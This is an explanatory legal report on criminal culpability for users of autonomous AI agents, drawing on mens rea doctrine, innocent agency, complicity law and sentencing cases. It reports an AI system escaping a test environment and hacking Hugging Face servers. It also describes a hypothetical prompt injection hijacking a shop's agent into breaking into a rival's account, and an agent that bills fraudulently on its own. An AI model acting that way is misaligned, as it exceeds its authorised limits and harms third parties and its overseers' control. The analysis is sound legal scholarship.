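# Should acting through autonomous AI agents raise or lower legal culpability?

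## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. People use agents to book travel, write code, buy goods and answer mail. Some also use them to commit crimes, and others give an agent a lawful task and later learn that it did something criminal while carrying it out. The agent cannot be guilty, because the law treats AI as software or property (Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). This report therefore asks about the user, the person who gave the agent its task, as distinct from the developer who built it and the deployer who offers or runs it. The question is whether a guilty user is more or less to blame than someone who did the same thing by hand.

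The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) asked the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines federal judges consult, for a general increase in sentences for crimes committed with AI. It wrote that AI can make crimes easier to commit, amplify their harm and help offenders delay or avoid detection. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, had already argued that crimes committed with AI should carry longer sentences for the same reason that gun crimes do, because the weapon makes them more dangerous, according to Daily Journal's *Federal prosecutors to seek tougher penalties for AI-enabled crimes*. Both were discussing AI in general. Agents arguably strengthen the case, because one person can start many of them at once and be elsewhere when the damage occurs.

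The argument for less blame rests on the user's mental state. Most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, and when an agent chooses a harmful act itself, the user may have neither intended it nor known about it. In an article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal briefings, practitioners consider an agent that begins filing fraudulent bills on its own initiative. They argue that no human has "knowingly" or "willfully" committed the fraud, and that the people behind the agent are at worst negligent. The same argument came up about AI companies in 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, who thinks it would be "pretty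 hard" to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it.

The two claims can both be true. One concerns consequences and the odds of escaping punishment, the other concerns a state of mind, and a person could easily cause more harm with less intent. They also apply at different stages of a criminal case. The Justice Department was considering a defendant who had already been convicted, while the Mondaq article questions whether there should be a conviction at all. Extending that doubt into a case for a lighter sentence for a guilty user requires a further claim, attenuated intent, which holds that a person's intent is weaker or more remote when an agent chose the harmful act.

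### Delegating to an agent

Definitions of "AI agent" vary, but they overlap enough for legal purposes. *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed scheme for classifying agents, describes software in which a large language model tracks its progress through a task, plans several steps towards a goal the user has set, uses outside tools to carry out the plan, and may act "without per-step human approval". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, counts a system as an agent only if it can make at least three tool calls by itself from a high-level request, change things on a computer as well as converse, cope with under-specified instructions, and do most of a task independently. It also cautions that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention, a point that matters more in criminal law than elsewhere.

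Krook distinguishes an ordinary chatbot, which tells you which train from Paris to London is best, from an agent, which books the ticket. A fraudster using a word processor picks each victim, writes each letter and presses "send" each time, knowing each time what he is doing. With an agent, he makes one decision about the goal and perhaps some limits, and everything between that decision and the victim's loss can happen without him. Staufer and colleagues make a similar distinction about how harm occurs. Chatbots often cause harm when a human acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that the chatbot wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. So when a chatbot is involved, a court can usually examine a later human act, but with an agent there may be only the first instruction.

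That instruction is often loose, because users tend to set goals in ordinary language. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. An agent can also go wrong through error, through misalignment (pursuing something other than what its instructions meant), or through prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads. A deviation is any resulting act that the user neither asked for nor authorised. It can be unclear whether an act qualifies, as in the hotel example, where the user did ask for a good hotel.

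A user's distance from the act is also a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without the user, and treats it as a design choice that can be made separately from the agent's capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Some stop and ask the user before an important step. A user who approved a money transfer just before the agent made it has a much weaker claim to have been remote from the act than one who was asleep at the time.

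### Liability, culpability and harm

Liability is the yes-or-no matter of whether a person committed the offence. It usually requires a wrongful act and a culpable mental state, according to *Artificial Guilt*, a Just Security guide for practitioners. Culpability is how blameworthy the person is for the offence, which is a matter of degree. Harm is what the victims suffered. The three often coincide, but they need not. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Although the harm was grave, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on tracing blame through AI systems, cites the case to show that the nearest human may be held liable regardless of how much control they actually had.

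Courts also decide guilt and punishment separately. A jury or judge first decides whether the defendant is guilty. A judge then sets the punishment within the legislature's limits, usually applying a lower standard of proof in the United States. Aggravating factors are facts that justify a heavier sentence, and mitigating factors are facts that justify a lighter one. A sentencing enhancement is a written rule that raises the sentence by a set amount or range once the court finds a specified fact.

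According to Just Security, the first stage, deciding guilt, is easy when someone deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. The analysis of the user's liability is "essentially unchanged", just as a human accomplice's help would not lessen the principal offender's guilt. The older doctrine of innocent agency supports the same conclusion, since it treats a person who commits a crime through someone or something not responsible for it as having committed it personally. But this leaves open how severely to punish the user, for example whether the sentence should be three years or five.

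### Four mental states

Lawyers call the mental state a crime requires *mens rea*, and the *Model Penal Code* sorts it into four kinds. *The Model Penal Code's Answer*, from an H2O open casebook, explains that the Code is a model, not law itself, and that many US legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. The Code's drafters wanted to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with terms ranked from most to least culpable.

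Under the Model Penal Code, a person acts purposely when causing the result is their conscious object, and knowingly when they are aware that the result is practically certain. LawShelf, a legal education site, gives the example of a woman who bombs an aeroplane carrying 100 passengers because she wants two of them dead. She kills those two purposely and the other 98 knowingly. A person acts recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, like a driver who sees a red light and speeds through it, hoping the crossing is empty. A person acts negligently when they should have been aware of such a risk but were not, like a driver who was reading a message and never saw the light. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross deviation from proper conduct, so an ordinary slip does not qualify.

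Two other rules in the Code matter for people who delegate to agents. First, when a crime requires knowledge of a fact, being aware of a high probability that the fact exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it does not. This covers much of what lawyers call wilful blindness, which is deliberately avoiding knowledge of a fact one believes is probably true. Second, when a statute doesn't specify a mental state, recklessness is enough but negligence is not. However, Congress never enacted the Code, and federal crimes typically require that the defendant acted knowingly or, in some areas, willfully, which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

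In the 2026 hacks, criminal liability depends heavily on which of the four mental states a crime requires. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes knowing or intentional access without authorisation, and nobody appears to have told the agents to break in anywhere. If so, Raj's doubts are well placed. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department does have statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". A company's mental state may also be judged differently once similar incidents have happened. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents were capable of this. That is a strong argument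 about recklessness, but it does not seem to establish knowledge, because knowing that something can happen falls well short of practical certainty that it will.

### What punishment is for

Whether a fact about an offence should lengthen the sentence depends on why the state punishes. US federal law requires judges to impose a sentence "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" to serve purposes that include just punishment and deterrence. In its letter, the Justice Department adds incapacitation, which the statute covers as protecting the public. The statute also lists rehabilitation, which has little to do with aggravating factors.

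Just punishment is a matter of desert, which means offenders should get what their wrongdoing merits. On this view, an aggravating factor has to show that the offender made a worse choice or is answerable for a greater harm. The same letter contains an example unrelated to AI. The federal guideline on human smuggling started at the same level whether the smuggler moved one migrant or five, and the department objected that the rule ignored the additional people.

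Deterrence is meant to discourage others from committing the same crime, so the relevant facts are those that make the crime more tempting, including a good chance of never being charged. The department's request for longer sentences where drug traffickers use anonymising technology fits deterrence better than desert, since a buyer is not harmed more when the seller is hard to trace. Incapacitation is meant to stop a particular offender from reoffending, so the relevant facts are how likely they are to do so and how much damage they could do if free. A user who has built a fraud operation that restarts with one keystroke looks dangerous by that measure, but locking the user up does not by itself stop an agent that is still running on a rented server.

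### The comparison test

Using an agent may change intent, harm and concealment all at once, so an effect of one of these can easily be mistaken for an effect of the agent itself. The comparison test is therefore whether using an agent should change the sentence when intent, harm and the chance of detection are held fixed. Suppose two men each intend to cheat the same forty firms, and they take the same sum and run the same risk of arrest, but one types the invoices himself and the other has an agent do it. The agent matters in its own right only if there is still a reason to sentence them differently. Otherwise, a judge should measure the harm, the concealment and the intent directly.

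A fair comparison leaves the mental state of the person on trial unchanged. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested a similar test to the US Senate that doesn't meet this condition. He said that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports on the OpenAI incidents, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. But an employee who breaks into a server knows he has no permission, so the substitution adds the guilty knowledge that, according to Johnson, prosecutors would struggle to find in any human at the company.

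Three invented cases put different minds behind the agent.

In Case A, a man tells an agent to defraud small businesses by sending them false invoices. He lets the agent choose the businesses and write the demands. The result is the fraud he asked for, so his purpose is clear even if he could not name a single victim.

In Case B, the manager of a clinic tells a billing agent to maximise reimbursements, without mentioning fraud. The agent starts to bill for costlier treatments than patients received. The manager ignores the warning signs: income per patient rises although the clinic is doing nothing new, and an insurer queries several of the codes. The Mondaq article gives a similar example, in which a struggling hospital's agent is told to maximise receipts and obey the law, but that hospital gets no warnings. The federal offence of health care fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison,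 applies only to those who act "knowingly and willfully", so the case against the manager depends mostly on what she noticed and what she made of it.

In Case C, a shop owner has an agent check competitors' prices online. He limits what it may do and keeps logs of what it does. A stranger has planted hostile text on one of the web pages it visits. The text hijacks the agent, which then breaks into a rival's account. The rival is as badly off as if the owner had ordered the break-in.

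## Deciding whose act it was

In Cases A, B and C, the agent took the last step before the loss when it sent the invoices, coded the bills or broke into the rival's account. A court has to decide whose acts those were before it can decide how much to blame anyone for them. If the agent was an instrument, the user committed the crime as fully as if he had done it by hand. If it was something like a partner, his share of the blame might be smaller than a lone offender's, or larger, because criminals who work together are more dangerous. If the agent's choice was an independent cause that breaks the link between the user and the result, the user did not commit the crime.

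### Using someone who is not responsible

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the go-between counts as an instrument. In *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case that Krook retells, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and handed the rest to their child, who died. The wife did not know about the poison, and the court convicted the husband of murder. By the same reasoning, only the smuggler is guilty when he asks an unwitting traveller to carry a present with cocaine sewn into the lining to a cousin abroad, and only the burglar is guilty when he lifts a six-year-old through a window.

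An AI agent is more like the child than the courier. The courier makes no relevant choices, but the child may decide which drawers to open and what to do when the dog barks. He may even understand that he is taking things. The burglar is still the one committing the crime, not a mere helper, because the child lacks responsibility however many choices he makes.

The doctrine has several written forms. Section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code makes a person accountable for an act if he causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do it and has the mental state the offence requires. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence himself or through another. The Rome Statute, the treaty under which the International Criminal Court tries genocide, war crimes and a few other grave offences, covers a person who commits a crime "through another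 person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". US federal law, in 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes as a principal anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if he did it directly.

The differences in wording matter because an AI agent is not a person. Read literally, the first three provisions don't cover it, since they all concern acts done through another human being. The federal provision does, because it requires only that the defendant wilfully caused an act. Some offences can be prosecuted without that provision because their own definitions include causing the act. The federal wire fraud statute, for example, applies to anyone who transmits a fraudulent message or causes one to be transmitted, which closely matches what the man in Case A did.

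Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), a person who commits an offence with the aid of generative AI, or who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" generative AI to commit one, may be guilty of that offence. StateScoop reported that the law closed a potential loophole (*Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes*, 2024). The provision addresses only guilt. It sets no penalty of its own, and nothing in it suggests that the user deserves more or less punishment than someone who committed the same offence without AI.

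Some scholars would fill the gap by extending the doctrine so that an AI system could count as the "other person" in the Rome Statute. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, thinks this unnecessary. He argues that an AI system is literally an instrument, unlike an innocent human whom a criminal uses as if they were one, so the system's user is a direct perpetrator. He gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that its autonomous weapons will strike civilian buildings, and compares this to pulling a trigger. He concedes that the label makes little difference, since the user is a perpetrator either way. It also makes little difference under section 25 of the German code, which treats committing an offence oneself and committing it through another the same way.

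### Whether the agent's choice breaks the link

The argument that the agent is an independent cause draws on a rule about people. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, a 2007 English case, a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction. As *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) explains, Lord Bingham reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so the supplier had not caused the injection. He relied partly on the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. On their account, a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, unless the two are acting together.

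Capps, in a dissertation on complicity, traces the conventional American view to a 1985 article by the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish. On this view, a person has not committed the crime himself if his conduct led to the harm through someone else's voluntary action. The law therefore needs separate rules for accomplices. A man who lends a getaway car has not legally caused the robbery, but he is guilty because he meant to help the people who committed it.

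*Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) compares two fatal accidents. In one, a father lends his car keys to a daredevil son who has never learned to drive, and the son kills someone. Kadish thinks most people would punish the father less than the son. In the other, a driver crosses a mountain in winter with bald tyres and bad brakes, skids and kills a hitchhiker. That death depended on a sudden rainstorm, a drop in temperature and the hitchhiker's presence, yet nobody thinks the driver less guilty because of that. Both deaths depended on further events, so probability cannot explain the difference. Kadish's explanation is that people see human actions as causes that are not themselves caused, and see weather as part of the ordinary run of events. He doesn't find this convincing "on a rational level", but he thinks it shapes the law.

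An agent resembles the son in some respects. It compares options, revises its plan and may well have more information about invoicing than the man who started it, so it is not absurd to call what it does "deliberate" and "informed". But the rule moves responsibility from one person to another. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom Lord Bingham also cited, wrote that the later actor "replaces" the earlier one as the person responsible. To do so, the later actor must be old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing and free of pressure that the first person created. The burglar's six-year-old cannot take over responsibility, and neither can an agent, at least while the law treats it as software.

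A user's ignorance of what an AI agent will do may show that he lacked intent or knowledge, but it does not show that anyone else became the author of the act. Some writers still think that autonomy separates the user from the act. *Operational Agency* contends that an AI system's own decision-making puts enough "causal and epistemic distance" between the human and the conduct to defeat the required mental state. This confuses epistemic distance, which concerns what the user knew, with the question of whose act it was. And a man who orders a fraud without caring how the agent carries it out still knows that it is a fraud.

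*AI Systems and Criminal Liability* (Sachoulidou, 2024) makes a more careful version of the argument. It treats an autonomous system that causes harm as an intermediary whose contribution counts against a human only as far as it is attributable to that human. The outcome may differ so much from what the designer or user could have expected that no causal link remains, and Sachoulidou would then rather accept a gap in responsibility than convict on an over-simplified view of causation. This seems right for unintended harm, but it is the ordinary requirement of foreseeability, which would equally protect a driver from the effects of a freak storm. It therefore gives the agent's "choice" no special power to break the causal link.

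Courts relax that requirement when the defendant wanted the result. The adage is that *intended consequences are never too remote*, and *Novus Actus and Beyond* offers a justification. Foreseeability protects people who could not have seen the harm coming and so had no reason to hold back. Someone trying to cause the harm already has a reason to hold back, however strangely it comes about. The adage has limits, since a nephew who recommends a cruise to his uncle, hoping that the ship will sink, has not killed him if it does. But when a user tells an agent to pick some firms and it picks forty he had never heard of, the harm has not come about strangely.

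If autonomy relieved people of liability, they would also have a reason to supervise their agents less, and the most careless users would have the best defence. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the worry that operators could escape liability by failing to control their programs.

The free-choice rule has critics even where every actor is human. The philosopher Joel Feinberg preferred to ask how expectable the later act was, voluntary or not, and how hard the first person had pushed the other towards it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this approach to *Field*, in which a man secretly drugged someone who had named him in his will, hoping to drive him to suicide. When that failed, he encouraged the victim to drink large amounts of whisky, and the victim died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. The victim chose to drink what he knew was whisky, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction.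 Feinberg's approach explains this result better than the free-choice rule does, because months of manipulation had done much to produce the victim's choice.

Feinberg's approach also makes attribution a matter of degree, which suits cases involving AI agents. If a user has to coax an agent past several refusals before it will write a false invoice, the user's conduct explains most of what happened. It explains less when an agent turns to fraud after a bland request about revenue, where more of the explanation is how the developer trained the system. If that is right, an act is more attributable to a user who had to overcome the agent's safeguards.

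A true break in the chain of causation can occur further along, because agents can hire people through online labour platforms. Krook imagines a user who has an agent organise a terrorist attack. The agent pays one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack and another to rent storage space. Each job is legal in itself, and a worker who knows only about his own job is an innocent agent, so the attack remains the user's act. But if a worker figures out the plan and carries on for the money, he has made a free, deliberate and informed choice and is an offender in his own right. The user may then be an accomplice instead of the direct perpetrator. That would help the user little in England, where, Krook notes, prosecutors can charge an accessory as a principal.

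### Hallevy's models and the gap between person and thing

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Hallevy proposed three models for crimes involving AI. He restated them in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019), and they remain a common starting point for the subject.

Perpetration via another treats the AI system as an innocent agent and either the programmer or the user as the possible perpetrator. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018), which summarises the models, compares the system to a child, a mentally deficient person or a dog that attacks on its owner's command. Direct liability would make the AI system itself the offender. For example, speeding requires no mental state, so a self-driving car that broke the limit could be liable under this model.

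Under the natural-probable-consequence model, a person is liable for an offence that nobody ordered the AI system to commit if it was a natural and probable consequence of how he programmed or used the system. The idea comes from accomplice law, where its results can be harsh. In *People v. Luparello*, a California case Kadish discusses, the defendant told his men to get information from someone "at any cost". They failed, and one of them later waited outside the man's home and shot him dead. The court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder, though he had not planned a killing. Kadish objects that the doctrine allows people to be convicted of crimes without the culpability those crimes require, sometimes for mere negligence. California has since stopped allowing murder convictions under this doctrine.

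*Luparello* is a poor precedent for users' liability, even though a prompt could easily include an instruction to get something "at any cost". Luparello was already a party to the assault he had encouraged, and the court extended his liability to another crime, whereas the clinic manager in Case B ordered no crime. Coco raises a further objection about a similar doctrine in international law, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, which makes members of a criminal plan answer for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. He argues that somebody must have committed the additional crime, and that a machine with neither legal personality nor a guilty mind cannot have done so.

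The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project, from which a book is due in 2027 or 2028, focuses on agents that break the law while pursuing a goal someone gave them, including cases where no human is culpable. It argues that such cases end in stalemate as long as criminal law recognises only persons and things. The project would place agents in between, as actors that may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, cannot be blamed or punished. Only humans would face punishment, either for failing to build in a mechanism to deter the agent from crime or for carelessly handing their own agency over to it.

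The new category changes nothing for a user who wanted the crime. If the agent is like a child, the user is like a burglar who sends a child through a window. The category may help more where the user wanted something lawful. A court that thinks of the agent as a thing may look only for a malfunction, whereas one that thinks of it as an actor will ask whether it was safe to give it that goal with so little supervision. Still, courts can already ask whether it was reckless to lend a car to someone who cannot drive or to let a dangerous dog loose, without needing a special category. The project's proposal therefore seems to bear more on what care the law should expect of users than on whose act it was.

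### Instigators and aiders

Even if a court went further and treated the agent as a full person who had committed the crime at the user's request, most legal systems would not reduce the user's penalty range. Yet the claim that indirection lowers blame should be strongest in this case, because another responsible person would stand between the user and the victim.

Under section 26 of the German criminal code, a person who intentionally induces someone else to commit an intentional offence is liable to the same penalty as the perpetrator. US federal law treats anyone who commands, induces or procures a crime as a principal, and English law has allowed courts to punish accessories as principals since at least 1861. A man who hires a killer therefore faces the penalty for murder, even if the killer chose the day and the weapon.

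German law reduces the penalty for an aider, who intentionally helps with another person's offence. Section 27 makes the reduction mandatory, and section 49 lowers the maximum term to three quarters of what the perpetrator faces. Basic fraud carries up to five years, so an aider can receive at most three years and nine months. For murder, a mandatory life sentence becomes a term of three to fifteen years. Some American states also punish some helpers less, through a separate offence of criminal facilitation. Kadish explains that these statutes cover people who knowingly help with a crime without having its success as their purpose, and set the punishment at a fraction of that for the crime itself.

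Users of AI agents usually do not resemble aiders. If they did, there would be a respectable legal basis for treating them as less culpable. An aider contributes to someone else's plan, while the man in Case A decided to commit the fraud himself and meant to keep the proceeds. If either of them is in the helper's role, it is the agent. Among human offenders, he is closest to the instigator, who decides that a crime will be committed and leaves others to carry it out. A better example of an aider would be someone who lends his paid agent account to a friend, knowing that the friend plans to defraud people with it. He would be less culpable because he played a small part in the friend's crime, not because the tool was an AI agent, and the reduction would be the same if he had lent a printer.

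Kadish's father deserves less punishment than the son he enabled, but this doesn't show that acting through an AI agent lowers culpability. The father was only reckless, and Kadish adds that a person who exercises his will to take part in a harm, as an instigator does, can be as culpable as the one who does it. The father also deserves less punishment partly because his son can bear the greater share of the blame, whereas an AI agent can bear none.

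A user who intends the crime therefore faces the same maximum sentence whether the agent counts as a thing, which makes him a perpetrator, or as a person, which makes him an instigator. A judge could still sentence him towards the lower end of the range, but would need a reason other than his indirect role, such as that he poorly understood what he was setting in motion.

### Whether user and agent form a group

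Comparing an AI agent with a person can also support a harsher sentence for the user, because the law often punishes people more when they commit crimes together. In *Callanan v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed consecutive sentences for extortion and for conspiring to commit it. It reasoned that a partnership in crime is more likely to succeed than one person and less likely to give up, and that it can attempt more complex crimes and may go on to commit crimes unrelated to its first purpose. Neal Katyal's *Conspiracy Theory* (2003) defended the extra punishment with evidence from psychology and economics that people in groups tend to adopt more extreme positions and develop loyalties that make it harder to leave, and that they gain from dividing the work. Katyal also valued conspiracy law as a way to make members inform on one another.

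As the law stands, a user and an agent cannot conspire. The general federal conspiracy statute requires "two or more persons", and a user who runs fifty agents is still one person. A conviction also requires an agreement, which the defendant must have joined knowingly and with the specific intent that the crime be carried out, according to Just Security. Two people who run one agent together may well be conspirators, but not because they used an agent.

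A legislature could change that, so the reasons for the extra punishment also need testing. Some apply to agents too. An agent can make a complex crime feasible for one person, will not quit out of fear, and might stray into other offences. But the dangers peculiar to groups mostly depend on what the members do to each other. A robber's partners may threaten him or call him a coward if he wants to back out, whereas a user who has second thoughts can usually just stop the agent. If he cannot, the problem is a lack of control over a machine. Katyal's point about informers does not apply either, because prosecutors cannot offer an agent a deal and do not need to if they can obtain the logs.

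Encouragement is the most plausible exception. Krook describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied that this was "very wise". Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. An agent could presumably encourage its user in the same way, but it is doubtful that this would justify a longer sentence. Williams, who firmly held that a person's free choice is his own, accepted that the influences behind it can properly count in sentencing, and a flattering chatbot's influence on a disturbed young man looks more like a mitigating factor.

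The main point that still holds in the conspiracy argument is that an agent lets one person do what used to take several. That is a reason to measure how much harm the user caused or attempted, but under the comparison test it doesn't justify punishing him more than someone who caused the same harm with the same intent by working longer hours.

### The act in Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the fraud is the man's own act. He intended it, and nobody else's free choice came between him and the victims. A federal prosecutor could rely on the wire fraud statute or on § 2(b), and a German one on section 25. It does not matter that he did not know which firms the agent would choose, just as it would not matter if he had mailed false invoices to every tenth name in a directory.

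Case B is harder because, under the usual doctrines, whether the act was the manager's depends on her mental state. Under the Model Penal Code, she is accountable for an innocent agent's conduct only if she had the state of mind the offence requires, and under § 2(b) she must have wilfully caused the false billing. She met neither requirement when she gave the instruction. But no other person's choice broke the causal link between her instruction and the bills, and she kept the agent running as the warning signs accumulated. If she realised what it was doing and let it continue, the later bills could be her act even if the first ones were not. Coco similarly argues that a user who realises that an AI system is acting unlawfully, has a legal duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing may be liable as a perpetrator.

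Case C does contain a free, deliberate and informed human act, the stranger's. He planted the text so that an agent would read it and obey, and he used the shop owner's agent much as the smuggler used the traveller. The break-in is his act, even though he neither owned the agent nor knew whose it was. The owner supplied the instrument, as the traveller supplied the suitcase. A prosecutor might reply that hostile text on web pages is a known danger and therefore, in Feinberg's terms, expectable. That reply would be stronger if the owner had let the agent act without restrictions. But he limited its powers, kept logs, and never wanted anyone's account broken into, so there is little basis for claiming that the act was the owner's.

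## Deciding what the user intended, knew or risked

In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent designs a pyramid scheme, hires people online to register a company and hold weekly meetings, and writes a fringe religion to inspire the recruits. The user returns a few weeks later and is shocked. Krook concludes that under existing law he is not guilty because he never intended a crime, even though his instruction started all of it.

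Cases like this make attenuated intent appealing. The user chose the goal but left the means to the agent. A swindler who cheats forty people by hand decides forty times to go ahead, while a user may decide only once, in general terms, without ever picturing a victim or a lie. If blame should depend on what people have in mind, the user seems to deserve less of it. The law already accepts that premise, since it punishes a deliberate killing more than a reckless one even though the harm is the same.

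This argument is strong for a user who wanted something lawful, and it largely restates the ordinary rules on mens rea. It is much weaker for a user who wanted the crime. A bomber who leaves a bag in a railway station does not picture his victims either, but he is no less guilty than someone who shoots a man he has chosen. A user can also be vague on purpose, and experiments on delegation suggest that people cheat more when they can give a machine a vague goal.

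### From an explicit order to an accident

A crime usually has several elements, and the Model Penal Code can require a different state of mind for each material one. Federal fraud law does something similar. In *Pereira v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld the mail fraud conviction of a man who had swindled his wife. He intended the swindle, but the only mailing was a cheque sent from one bank to another, and the Court required only that he could have foreseen it. A federal appeals court likewise upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, because he meant to get into other people's computers, whether or not he meant to damage them.

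Much of what a user failed to picture is therefore legally irrelevant. To be guilty, the man in Case A must have intended to cheat, but he need not have thought about any particular email. The user's state of mind matters for the elements that make the conduct criminal, which are the deception in fraud and the lack of permission in hacking.

An explicit order to commit a crime settles those elements. An order to try lawful means first and break in if they fail also settles them, because under the Code a conditional purpose is still a purpose, unless the condition would prevent the harm that the offense is meant to prevent.

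Intent is harder to infer when the instruction is innocently worded. Suppose a landlord tells an agent on Monday to get the last three tenants out of a building by Friday. He knows that a lawful eviction takes months. He doesn't mention threats, but almost no lawful method could meet that deadline, so a jury could infer that he meant the agent to use unlawful means. If he gives it a year instead, the deadline no longer supports that inference, though he may still realise that the agent could start harassing people.

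Whether that realisation makes him guilty depends on the offence and the country. American fraud statutes generally require an intent to defraud, while recklessness is enough for some other crimes, such as endangering people. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 covers someone who dishonestly makes a statement for gain, knowing that it might be misleading. In German courts, a person who foresees a possible result and accepts it is treated as having intended it, a concept known as *dolus eventualis*, and Italian law has a similar one. A user who would count as merely reckless in an American court could therefore be an intentional offender in a German one. How much delegation weakens intent depends partly on how broadly a legal system defines intent.

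Acts the user had no reason to expect are at the far end of the range. In Case C, a stranger hijacked the shop owner's agent. The owner knew at most that such attacks happen, and he had taken precautions against them. If he lacked the mental state the offence requires, he should be acquitted, so there would be no sentence to reduce.

### Reading intent from a system's design

Defendants rarely admit their intent, so courts infer it from their conduct. When a machine carried out the acts, how the defendant set it up is part of the evidence.

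In 2011 Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, used two computer programs he had commissioned. The programs placed a small order that he wanted to fill and much larger orders on the other side of the market that he did not want to fill. The large orders created a false impression of supply or demand, which moved the price towards his small order, and the programs then cancelled them. A full cycle of buying and selling took about two-thirds of a second. In ten weeks the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million. Federal law calls this spoofing, and the offence requires that the trader intended to cancel an order when placing it, but Coscia could not have thought about each order separately.

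Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, explained for a federal appeals court why a jury could still find that intent. The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or once one of them was partly filled, or once the small order had gone through. Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway, so cancellation alone would have proved little. But on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders went through, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. When asked why only the large orders had these cancellation rules, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." The court upheld his conviction and three-year sentence, so his one general decision supplied the intent for every order that carried it out.

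In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a civil case from Singapore, the courts had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. In April 2017 a failure at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, caused its system to close out some customers' positions and buy ether on their behalf at the best price available. That price was 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. It came from the software of a trading firm, B2C2, whose programmer had set it for times when the exchange had almost no other orders. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that B2C2 had taken advantage of a mistake, but nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades until they were complete.

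The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) examined the programmer's knowledge, because a deterministic program does only what it is programmed to do. It held that his knowledge mattered from the time of programming until the contract was made. Knowledge gained after programming also counted if he, or whoever was running the program, learned of a mistake and let the program continue in order to exploit it. He did not have to foresee the particular mistake, as long as he had the relevant type in mind, because "programmers are not expected to be prophets". The court found that B2C2's programmer neither knew nor should have known of the customers' mistaken belief. Four judges, forming the majority, held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

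*Quoine* is about contracts, but its points about type and timing fit criminal law well. A user who expects his agent to defraud somebody can be culpable without knowing who the victim will be. A user who starts an agent innocently can also become culpable if he finds out what it is doing and leaves it on.

The court's method of inferring a programmer's state of mind from a program's output is less useful for AI agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* explains that a deterministic algorithm always produces the same output from the same input. Agents built on language models often produce different outputs from the same input. The cancellation rules in Coscia's programs revealed what he wanted because somebody had to write them. A false invoice from an agent told to "recover more revenue" reveals much less about the user, since the same instruction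 might have produced an honest invoice the day before. Prosecutors will need evidence of the user's own choices, such as earlier drafts of the prompt, the limits he removed and the messages he opened. If he ran the same prompt again after seeing the false invoice, that would be about as strong evidence of what he wanted as Coscia's cancellation rules were.

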